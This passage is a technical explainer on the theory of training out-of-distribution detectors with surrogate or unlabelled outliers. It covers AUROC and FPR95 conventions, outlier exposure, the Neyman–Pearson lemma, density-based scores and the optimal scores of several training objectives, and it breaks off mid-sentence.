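# Training out-of-distribution detectors on auxiliary or unlabelled outliers: the theory

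## The detection problem and training with outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. A common test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including automobiles and trucks. A classifier for these classes gives any image ten probabilities that sum to one, and it can give a photograph of a house number a 99% probability of being a truck. A detector should flag that photograph before anyone relies on the answer. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model for certain kinds of skin lesion may receive an image of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion.

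In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the distribution the model is meant for. All other inputs are OOD data, or outliers, and they vary widely in how closely they resemble ID data. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a house number is far-OOD because it is plainly unlike anything in the ten classes. A pickup truck is near-OOD. It has a class in the related dataset CIFAR-100 but not in CIFAR-10.

Some detectors train only on ID data. Others also train on stand-in outliers, or on unlabelled deployment data that mixes normal inputs and outliers. The theory of such training mostly concerns the problem that later outliers may not resemble those used in training.

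### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most detectors compute an OOD score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and compare it with a threshold $t$. They accept $x$ as ID if $s(x) \ge t$ and flag it otherwise, so a higher score means that $x$ looks more ID, though some papers flip the sign. The simplest score for a classifier is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of its class probabilities. With $t = 0.8$, the detector accepts an image of a house number that gets 0.99 for "truck" and flags one whose largest probability is 0.4.

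A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and its miss rate is the share of outliers it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate, so neither rate is enough to judge a detector on its own.

FPR95 handles this by fixing one of them: set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then report the miss rate. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random outlier, with ties counting half:

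$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{in}}) > s(X_{\text{out}})\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(X_{\text{in}}) = s(X_{\text{out}})\big).$$

Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.6. The ID input scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative score gives 0.5. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it does not show how hard a good one is to find. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a deployed system needs a single threshold for whatever outliers turn up, while benchmarks often let the threshold vary between outlier datasets.

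FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but papers disagree about which class is positive. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023), ID samples are usually the positive class, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which introduced outlier exposure, instead treats outliers as positive. Its FPR95 is the fraction of ID inputs flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Both conventions were still in use in 2026, the first in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the second in *MorphSNN* (2026). Statisticians use different terms again and call a flagged ID input a type I error.

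| Mistake | ID counts as positive | Outliers count as positive | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (ID input flagged) | false negative | false positive | type I error |
| Miss (outlier accepted) | false positive | false negative | type II error |

The difference can be enormous. Imagine a detector that scores 90% of outliers below every ID input and the other 10% above every ID input. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs misses 10% of the outliers. To catch 95% of the outliers, the threshold has to climb into that top group, and then the detector flags every ID input. So the same detector has an FPR95 of 10% under one convention and 100% under the other. (Its AUROC is 0.9 either way.)

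From here on, FPR95 means the miss rate when 95% of ID inputs pass. An engineer can set the threshold for this version from ID data alone. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) and the later *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) use Neyman–Pearson classification, which minimises the type II error while keeping the type I error at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this means finding the detector with the lowest FPR95.

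### What the learner has to work with

In the simplest setting, the learner has only labelled ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) formalise this setting in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Test inputs come from a mixture of the ID distribution and some outlier distribution, in unknown proportions. The learner must handle every pair of ID and outlier distributions in a set fixed in advance, called the domain space. No training example shows where the outliers lie, so any guarantee must rest on assumptions about the domain space and the detectors the learner may choose from.

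A second possibility is to add a clean set of surrogate outliers, which are auxiliary data, known not to be ID, that stand in for the outliers the detector will meet after training (the test outliers). Hendrycks and colleagues took the surrogates for their CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) formalises the problem with three distributions, one each for ID data, surrogates and test outliers. The learner gets samples from only the first two, and the surrogate distribution may differ arbitrarily from that of the test outliers.

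Clean surrogates have costs, as Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues argue in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022). Someone has to collect the data and weed out anything that overlaps with the ID classes, and the result may still be a poor match for what the system meets in use. Their alternative is wild data, the unlabelled stream of inputs that a deployed model receives anyway. They model it as a mixture,

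$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}, \qquad 0 < \pi \le 1,$$

where the contamination fraction $\pi$ is the share of outliers. If $\pi = 0.1$, then 10,000 wild images contain about 1,000 outliers, but no label says which ones they are. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start from the same mixture.

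The choice is therefore between reliably labelled outliers that may come from the wrong distribution and unlabelled outliers from a better one. How well the second option works depends on how stable the environment is. Katz-Samuels and colleagues distinguish a stationary setting, where test outliers follow the same distribution as the outliers in the wild data, from a non-stationary one, where they do not. Guarantees for mixtures also need further conditions, because a learner cannot determine $P_{\text{out}}$ directly from the mixture.

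### The outlier exposure loss

Outlier exposure (OE) is the best-known way of using clean surrogates. It trains a classifier to be accurate on ID data and as uncertain as possible on surrogates. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, out of $k$ classes. Hendrycks and colleagues take an already trained classifier and fine-tune it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{sur}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big], \qquad H(\mathcal{U}; f(x')) = -\frac1k\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log f_c(x').$$

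The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on ID data, where $y$ is the correct label. For a truck, the loss is about 0.11 when the predicted probability of "truck" is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1.

The second term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ to the classifier's output on a surrogate $x'$. It is smallest when all classes get equal probability. With ten classes, each gets 0.1 and the term equals $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. If the output is instead 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the other nine, the term is about 4.15. Minimising it therefore pushes the maximum softmax probability on surrogates towards 0.1, its lowest possible value. OE needs no eleventh "none of these" class, since the score comes from the same ten outputs.

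The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using validation outliers kept separate from the test outliers, so that classification accuracy would barely drop. The uniform target suits classifiers. For models that estimate data density, they instead used a ranking loss, which penalises the model unless it assigns sufficiently higher likelihood to ID inputs than to surrogates.

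Training on surrogate outliers would be of little use if the classifier learned only to recognise those surrogates. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues hypothesised that, although modelling the whole ID distribution is difficult, a network can learn heuristics for telling whether an input is unfamiliar, and that these heuristics carry over to outlier distributions it has never seen. Their experiments on image and text models supported this hypothesis.

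Minimising the training loss does not guarantee low risk on test outliers. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, training minimises an ID risk plus a weighted risk on surrogate outliers, whereas the user wants a small ID risk plus a small risk on test outliers, which do not appear in the training objective. If low risk on surrogates does lead to low risk on test outliers, the reason must be how the two distributions are related or how networks extrapolate.

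### Some learning theory

The theorems on training detectors with outliers use four ideas from statistical learning theory. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard definitions of the first three.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning formally defines learning from random examples. In its "agnostic" form, a class of prediction rules is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples from any distribution, has probability at least $1-\delta$ of returning a rule whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. Fang and colleagues adapt this to detection by requiring the expected excess error to shrink to zero at the same rate for every pair of distributions in the domain space.

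Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that meets the PAC requirement for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For yes/no rules in the agnostic setting, it grows like $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ measures how rich the class of rules is. Halving the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many examples.

That $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. The class of detectors that threshold a fixed score has VC dimension 1, because it can accept or flag any single input but can never accept the lower-scoring of two inputs while flagging the higher-scoring one. A class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

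Rademacher complexity is a data-dependent measure of how rich a function class is. Each of $n$ examples is given a random sign, plus or minus one, and the complexity measures how strongly the best-fitting function in the class correlates with these signs, on average. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the standard bound, under which the gap between training and test averages is, with high probability, at most twice this complexity plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) shows that for yes/no rules the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, and it can be much smaller on benign data.

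These quantities can be uninformative for deep networks. A network large enough to fit random labels correlates almost perfectly with random signs, which makes the bound vacuous. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantee has this problem and point to features of their training that should constrain the network, such as a penalty on large weights. They offer one of these features, the regularising effect of also having to classify ID data well, only as a conjecture.

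Even tight bounds would have a more basic limitation, because they all compare a sample with the distribution that produced it. A million surrogates give a very good estimate of the miss rate on surrogates, but by themselves they give no information about the miss rate on test outliers.

### Three senses of coverage

People often say that surrogates should "cover" the test outliers. The word can mean at least three things, and Kalan and Kpotufe's results help distinguish them. In a toy example, each input is a single number, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all outliers are normal with standard deviation 1 around some other mean. A detector that flags every input above 1.645 has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

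Coverage of support means that surrogates can fall wherever test outliers can. Without it, some region may contain test outliers but no surrogates or ID data. Accepting everything in that region and flagging everything in it would then score the same on any measure available in training, but give very different results on test outliers. Even with shared support, a detector trained on surrogates can miss most test outliers. For example, if surrogates are normally distributed around 2 and test outliers around −3, they have the same support because normal distributions spread over the whole line. But the best detector for those surrogates flags large values, so it would accept almost all the test outliers.

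Coverage in the ranking sense concerns the likelihood ratio, which is the outlier density at an input divided by the ID density there. Under mild conditions, the best detector at any false-alarm rate flags the inputs where this ratio is highest. Surrogates therefore give the same best detectors as the test outliers if their likelihood ratios rank inputs in the same order. In the toy case, the ratio for outliers with mean $a$ is $\exp(ax - a^2/2)$, which rises with $x$ for every positive $a$. Surrogates around 10 and test outliers around 3 therefore give the same ranking, even though they hardly overlap.

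Agreement on the ranking determines what a learner with unlimited data would find. With a finite sample, the number of surrogates near the decision boundary, the line between accepting and flagging, also matters. With a thousand surrogates around 10, any cut-off from 1.645 to about 6 will almost certainly catch all of them while keeping false alarms within 5%, so the training errors give no reason to prefer one cut-off to another. On test outliers around 3, the cut-off at 1.645 misses about 9% and the cut-off at 6 misses nearly all. Surrogates around 2 would have ruled out the higher cut-off.

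In one dimension, a learner can avoid this by always using its full 5% allowance of false alarms, which forces the cut-off down to 1.645. With images, countless differently shaped boundaries give the same 5% false-alarm rate, and the learner needs outliers close to those boundaries to tell which is best.

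## The best score depends on the outliers assumed

If we knew the ID density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and the outlier density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ exactly, a classical theorem would give us the best detector without any learning. The theorem makes the likelihood ratio $L(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ the target for any detector trained with outliers. It also shows how much the best detector depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, which nobody knows in practice.

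### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a detector flags $x$ exactly when $L(x) \ge \lambda$, and its false-alarm rate is $\alpha$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ or less has a lower miss rate.

One way to see why is to treat $\alpha$ as a budget. Flagging a region costs its share of ID inputs and catches its share of outliers, so $L$ measures outliers caught per unit of cost. Imagine that inputs come in four kinds:

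| Kind | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 0.06 |
| B | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| C | 4% | 32% | 8 |
| D | 1% | 3% | 3 |

If a detector may flag at most 5% of ID inputs, the best detector flags kind B and catches 60% of the outliers. A detector that flags the rarest ID inputs, kinds C and D, also reaches the 5% limit but catches only 35% of the outliers.

The general proof is short. Let $h^*(x)$ be 1 where the likelihood-ratio detector flags $x$ and 0 where it accepts, and let $h$ be any rival with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. Then for every $x$,

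$$\big(h^*(x) - h(x)\big)\big(p_{\text{out}}(x) - \lambda\, p_{\text{in}}(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

Both brackets are at least zero where $h^*$ flags an input and at most zero where it accepts one, so their product is never negative. Integrating over all inputs shows that the share of outliers $h^*$ catches exceeds the share $h$ catches by at least $\lambda$ times the false-alarm rate of $h^*$ minus that of $h$. This difference in false-alarm rates is not negative because $h^*$ uses the whole false-alarm budget, so $h^*$ catches at least as large a share of outliers as $h$ does.

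The converse nearly holds too. As Kalan and Kpotufe set out, any other detector with the lowest miss rate must agree with $h^*$ except where $L(x) = \lambda$ or on sets of probability zero. (Sometimes no $\lambda$ gives exactly $\alpha$. Flagging borderline inputs at random then uses up the remaining budget.)

The same ranking works for every $\alpha$, so a score that falls whenever $L$ rises has the lowest miss rate at each false-alarm rate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that such a score therefore also has the highest possible AUROC for that pair of distributions.

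### Scores with the same ranking

A more familiar quantity gives the same ranking. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, with $\pi$ strictly between 0 and 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular input is ID:

$$P(\text{ID}\mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,L(x)}.$$

For any value of $\pi$, the probability that an input is ID falls as $L(x)$ rises. If 10% of inputs are outliers, two inputs with likelihood ratios of 0.5 and 4 have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.69 of being ID. If half are outliers, the probabilities drop to 0.67 and 0.20. The order stays the same, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 accepts both inputs in the first case and only one in the second. A wrong guess at $\pi$ therefore doesn't change the ranking, but it can badly misplace a threshold chosen in advance.

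In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) call two scores $f$ and $g$ equivalent if they have equal AUROC for all pairs of ID and outlier distributions. They prove that this holds exactly when $f = \phi(g)$ for some strictly increasing function $\phi$.

One direction holds because an increasing function preserves every comparison between two inputs, including ties. For the other direction, suppose the ID distribution produces only $x$ and the outlier distribution only $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are any two inputs. The AUROC of $f$ is then 1 if $f(x) > f(y)$, one half if they tie and 0 otherwise. Since $g$ has the same AUROC for these two distributions, it must order $x$ and $y$ the same way. This is true for any $x$ and $y$, so $f$ and $g$ rank all inputs the same way.

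Equivalent scores also have the same FPR95. The condition must hold "for all pairs" because two scores that rank inputs differently can easily reach the same AUROC on one benchmark. With the theorem, we can compare the scores implied by particular training losses without running an experiment, by checking whether each is an increasing function of $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$.

### Density as discrimination from noise

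Many detectors seem to assume nothing about outliers. They estimate the ID density and flag inputs where it is low. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes finding these low-density regions as the objective of anomaly detection, and notes that many methods target an increasing transformation of the density, such as its logarithm. By the equivalence theorem, such a transformation doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

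But this score has an outlier distribution too. Suppose all inputs lie in the unit cube, as images do when each pixel value is between 0 and 1, and suppose outliers are uniform noise. Then $p_{\text{out}}(x) = 1$ everywhere, and

$$P(\text{ID}\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi/(1-\pi)},$$

which rises with $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and with nothing else. Ranking inputs by ID density is therefore the same as ranking them by how well an ideal classifier can tell them from uniform noise. The link is an old one. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and treat the resulting search for density level sets as a binary classification problem.

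Training a classifier against noise is a poor way to estimate a density in high dimensions. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that the method finds the right level sets in the limit of infinite data, but that filling the space would take massive amounts of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the density itself is a poor target, because telling photographs of cars and animals from random static gives little useful information about photographs of anything else.

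When the outliers are not uniform noise, an inaccurate estimate of the ID density can detect them better than the true density. Zhang and colleagues showed this with GLOW, a type of generative model that can compute the density of any image. They treated the distribution of a GLOW model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true ID distribution, so they knew the exact density. Then they trained a second model for only 50 epochs on 40,000 samples from the first. With photographs of celebrities as outliers, the exact density reached an AUROC of 0.96, and the second model's density reached 0.98. The second model's errors happened to lower the scores of the faces more than those of the ID images.

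### What a change of coordinates does

"Uniform" also has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure the inputs. Imagine a workshop that makes cubes with edges between 0 and 1 cm, where the edge length $x$ has density $2x$, so that larger cubes are more common. An inspector could just as well record each cube's face area or its volume. If $z$ is the new measurement, the density becomes

$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\Big/\,\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|,$$

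because stretching a region spreads the same probability over more space. For the volume, $z = x^3$ and $dz/dx = 3x^2$, so the density is $2x/3x^2 = 2/(3x)$. It now falls as cubes get larger.

| Measurement | Density for edge 0.2 cm | Density for edge 0.8 cm | Lowest-density 5% of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.4 | 1.6 | edges below 0.22 cm |
| Face area | 1 | 1 | undefined, as all cubes tie |
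| Volume | 3.33 | 0.83 | edges above 0.97 cm |

Two inspectors have perfect knowledge of the same production line, but the one who records edge lengths flags the smallest cubes and the one who records volumes flags the largest, because they implicitly assume different outliers. The first assumes noise that is uniform in edge length, which is equally dense around 0.2 cm and 0.8 cm. The second assumes noise that is uniform in volume, which has density $3x^2$ in edge length $x$ and so is sixteen times as dense around 0.8 cm as around 0.2 cm.

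The likelihood ratio does not have this problem. If the outliers stay uniform in edge length, their density in terms of volume is 8.33 for the small cube and 0.52 for the large one. Dividing the ID density by the outlier density gives 0.4 and 1.6, the same ratios as for edge length, because the factor $|dz/dx|$ appears in both densities and cancels.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) show that, under mild conditions, they can take any continuous positive score that stays above some fixed minimum and construct invertible new coordinates in which the ID density at each point equals that score. The construction changes only one coordinate, however many there are. Even if the ID data must keep a particular distribution, such as a standard normal, they can still swap the densities of any two chosen points in two or more dimensions.

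In high dimensions, most samples can lie far from the peak of the density. Some detectors therefore flag inputs whose log-density is unusually far from the ID average, in either direction. This popular alternative to flagging low density has the same weakness, because suitable coordinates can make the ID density constant, as face area does for the cubes. Every input then has the average log-density, so the detector flags none of them.

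Low density can also be a misleading sign of an outlier in ordinary coordinates, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. Le Lan and Dinh used these values to generate an image in which most pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the outliers, but a low-density detector picks out only the grey. This is because the shades of black fill a thousand times as much of the colour space as the white does, so black and white pixels have the same density.

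### Where the assumed outliers never fall

Unlike uniform noise, real surrogates leave much of the input space empty. Wherever $p_{\text{out}}(x) = 0$ and $p_{\text{in}}(x) > 0$, the likelihood ratio is zero and $P(\text{ID}\mid x) = 1$, even if ID data are rare there.

Suppose ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution and surrogates are uniform between 2 and 4. The ID density at −6 is about $6 \times 10^{-9}$, so a million ID samples would almost certainly include nothing near it. Yet the ideal detector for these surrogates gives −6 the highest possible score, the same as it gives to 0, and so accepts any test outlier there. Now replace 1% of the surrogates with uniform noise between −10 and 10. The likelihood ratio at −6 rises from zero to about 82,000, compared with 28 at 2.5, which is inside the original surrogate range. The ideal detector now ranks −6 as far more suspicious than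 2.5. A trained detector would need enough noise samples in the empty regions to learn the same ranking, which is feasible on a line but not in the space of all images.

Where the ID and outlier densities are both zero, their ratio is undefined, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an outlier distribution that covers the whole input space. Kalan and Kpotufe instead consider only detectors that flag everything outside the ID support. In one of their examples, ID inputs lie between −2 and 2 and become rarer towards the ends, surrogates are uniform between 1 and 2, and test outliers are uniform between 4/3 and 8/3. A detector that flags only inputs from 1.5 to 2 is optimal for the surrogates, and so is one that flags everything from 1.5 upwards. On the test outliers, the first misses 62.5% and the second 12.5%. Kalan and Kpotufe's restriction rules out the first detector, but it would not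 help with the input at −6, where ID data are extremely rare but not impossible.

### No best score without an outlier distribution

Zhang and colleagues prove that for essentially any score computed from the ID distribution, there is an outlier distribution on which the score does no better than chance. They construct it by keeping the distribution of scores the same and changing how probability is spread among inputs that share a score. When a score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, many different images can share a score, so there are many ways to do this.

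Their example uses ID data from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. They create outliers by moving each point onto the diagonal line through the centre while keeping its distance the same. The outliers then have the same densities as ID data, so the true log-density has an AUROC of 0.5. But a detector that flags points exactly on the diagonal would catch every outlier with a false-alarm rate of zero.

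A score is thus optimal only for a given outlier distribution. Someone who never specifies that distribution still assumes one through their choice of surrogate outliers or of the coordinates in which they measure density.

Some choices of outliers are less arbitrary than others, because nobody needs a detector for all conceivable outliers. Zhang and colleagues argue that we would not expect to find a house number among even infinitely many samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If so, every house number has a true in-distribution density of zero. The true density then separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, and it still does after any change of coordinates, because a density of zero remains zero.

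On this view, estimation errors explain the well-known failure in which generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Even small errors can cause this. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 possible outliers, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the outliers, spread evenly. Each outlier then gets a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each ID image only $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so the model ranks every outlier above every ID image. Its average log-likelihood on ID data barely changes, from −13.8155 to −13.8256.

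Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the ID density positive everywhere. This brings back the dependence on coordinates. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. Still, if the two sets of images lie far apart compared with the noise, the true density in ordinary pixel coordinates would separate them almost perfectly. The objection therefore weakens the case for a guarantee that holds in all coordinates more than the case for using density in sensible ones.

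Restrictions can also single out a score when the distributions overlap. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) considers an adversary who may choose any outlier distribution from a permitted set. Flagging low-density regions is optimal for a detector that must give yes-or-no answers if, roughly, for each outlier distribution that puts more probability on one region than another, the set also contains one that offsets the difference.

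A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Let ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and let outliers be normal with standard deviation 1 around $a$ or $-a$, with equal probability. The likelihood ratio is

$$L(x) = e^{-a^2/2}\;\frac{e^{ax} + e^{-ax}}{2},$$

which rises with the distance of $x$ from zero, whatever the value of $a$. Flagging inputs far from zero is therefore optimal even for someone who has no idea how far away the outliers are.

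Wrongly assuming that the outliers are symmetric raises the miss rate only modestly here. If all the outliers lie around 3, or all around −3, a detector that flags both tails with a 5% false-alarm rate misses about 15% of them. The earlier one-sided cut-off at 1.645 misses 9% if they lie around 3 and nearly all if they lie around −3.

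## What each training objective estimates

For a given set of surrogates, it is best to rank inputs by $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$. But most detectors trained with outliers also have to classify the ID data, and some end up with a score that mixes the two tasks. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the score for each of four common objectives from its population optimum, the output of a model that has unlimited data and can represent any function.

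Three quantities are enough to express what each objective estimates. For an input $x$, let $i$ be $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ when ID data and surrogates are mixed as in training. Let $p_k$ be the probability that $x$ belongs to class $k$ of $K$, given that it is ID, and let $m$ be the largest $p_k$. A sharp photograph of a truck has $i$ and $m$ both near 1, while a blurry photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog may have $i$ near 1 but $m$ near 0.5.

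Each training loss is an average over inputs, so a fully flexible model can minimise it separately at each $x$. At a given $x$, a fraction $i$ of the training examples are ID and the remaining $1-i$ are surrogates.

### A discriminator and a background class

A binary discriminator outputs one number $q$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is ID. With the cross-entropy loss, its average loss at $x$ is

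$$-i\log q-(1-i)\log(1-q).$$

The derivative is zero at $q=i$, so the discriminator's score is $s_1=i$.

Another option is to add a "background" class to the classifier and label every surrogate with it. At $x$, the ordinary classes then occur with frequencies $ip_1,\dots,ip_K$ and the background class with frequency $1-i$. The optimal network outputs these frequencies, because predicting them minimises cross-entropy.

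This network gives two scores. The first is one minus the background probability, which is again $s_1=i$. The second is the largest probability among the $K$ ordinary classes, $s_2=i\,m$, which is high only if the input looks ID and clearly belongs to one class.

### Outlier exposure

If the two terms of the OE loss have equal weight and the network gives class $k$ the probability $q_k$, the average loss at $x$ is

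$$i\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(-\log q_k)+(1-i)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1K(-\log q_k).$$

Collecting the terms for each class turns this into

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k\log q_k,\qquad t_k=i\,p_k+\frac{1-i}{K}.$$

The $t_k$ are never negative and add up to $i+(1-i)=1$, so they form a probability distribution. The loss is therefore an ordinary cross-entropy with $t$ as its target. It equals the entropy of $t$, which the network cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $t$ to $q$, which is zero only when $q=t$. The optimal prediction is thus $q_k=t_k$, and the maximum softmax probability becomes

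$$s_3=i\,m+\frac{1-i}{K}=i\Big(m-\frac1K\Big)+\frac1K.$$

This is $s_2$ plus $(1-i)/K$, because OE spreads the outlier share of the probability, $1-i$, evenly over the $K$ classes, including the top one. A background class would receive that whole share instead.

The extra term can reverse a ranking. Take two inputs with $K=10$:

| Input | $i$ | $m$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
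| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.38 |

Input A is probably ID but hard to classify. Input B is more likely an outlier, but if it is ID, its class is obvious. $s_1$ and $s_2$ are higher for A, though $s_2$ only slightly, while $s_3$ is higher for B. The difference between $s_2$ and $s_3$ shrinks as the number of classes grows. With the same $i$ and $m$ but 100 classes, $s_3$ is higher for A, at 0.3220 against 0.3215 for B.

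For OE, the weight $\lambda$ on the surrogate term also partly determines which score the network learns. It changes the effective mix of training data, so that $i=1/(1+\lambda L)$, where $L$ is the likelihood ratio. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect the ranking by $s_1$, but it can change the rankings by $s_2$ and $s_3$. If the values in the table come from $\lambda=1$, halving $\lambda$ raises $i$ to 0.89 for A and 0.52 for B, and $s_2$ then ranks B above A as well. Doubling $\lambda$ instead makes $s_3$ rank A above B.

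### Energy training with margins

Energy training, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks quite different. A classifier computes a raw output $z_k$, called a logit, for each class before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The energy of an input is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}.$$

Training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss to push the energy $E$ down on ID data and up on surrogates. The penalty is $\max(0,E-a)^2$ on ID inputs and $\max(0,b-E)^2$ on surrogates, with margins $a<b$. The detector's score is $-E$.

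Adding a constant $c$ to every logit lowers the energy by $c$ but does not change the softmax probabilities. The network can therefore give $x$ any energy it likes without disturbing its classification, which means that the two parts of the loss do not compete. The classification part is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal $p_k$. As for the energy, below $a$ only the surrogate penalty is active and pushes it up, and above $b$ only the ID penalty is active and pushes it down. Between the margins, the average penalty is

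$$i(E-a)^2+(1-i)(b-E)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$E=i\,a+(1-i)\,b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad -E=i\,(b-a)-b.$$

Since $b-a$ is positive, $-E$ depends only on $i$ and increases with it, so energy training ranks inputs in the same order as $s_1$. With margins of −20 and −5, input A has an energy of −17 and input B has −10.25, so A is scored as more ID, as it is by the discriminator.

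### When the classifier term helps

If the surrogates follow the same distribution as the test outliers, no score beats $s_1$, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Using $m$ therefore cannot improve detection and can worsen it, since $s_2$ and $s_3$ rank some inputs differently from $s_1$. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this a bias and give an example in which it severely degrades $s_3$.

For example, a classifier might be trained to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country and the other is national. Half the training photographs for each country show the common side, which gives no clue to the country, so $m=1/K$ there. The surrogates are poker chips, which look nothing like coins, so they have $i=0$ and $s_3=1/K$. The common sides have $i=1$ but also $s_3=1/K$. OE therefore gives half of its ID data the same score as the chips, even when the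 test outliers are those same chips. Any threshold that accepts 95% of coins also accepts every chip, so the FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 0.75. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ separate coins from chips perfectly; $s_2$, for example, is $1/K$ for a common side and 0 for a chip.

Longer training would not fix this, because common-side photographs carry every country's label equally often and so together affect the network in the same way as the uniform label on a chip.

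When the surrogates are poor, the classifier term can help. Where surrogates never fall, $i$ is 1 even if test outliers are common there. Suppose such an outlier has $i=1$ and the classifier's top probability for it is 0.3, while an ordinary ID input has $i=0.95$ and $m=0.9$. Then $s_1$ ranks the outlier higher, but $s_2$ gives it 0.3 and the ID input 0.855. This only works if the classifier is unsure about the outlier. It doesn't help if the classifier gives a house number a 99% probability of being a truck. The derivation doesn't determine which will happen, because $p_k$ is undefined where the ID density is zero, so any network output there is extrapolation.

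The classifier term is also right for a slightly different job. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, study a system that should reject outliers and also ID inputs that it would probably misclassify. Suppose a wrong answer on an accepted ID input costs 1, rejecting an ID input costs $c$, and accepting an outlier costs $d$. After rescaling the costs, their optimal rule is to reject $x$ when

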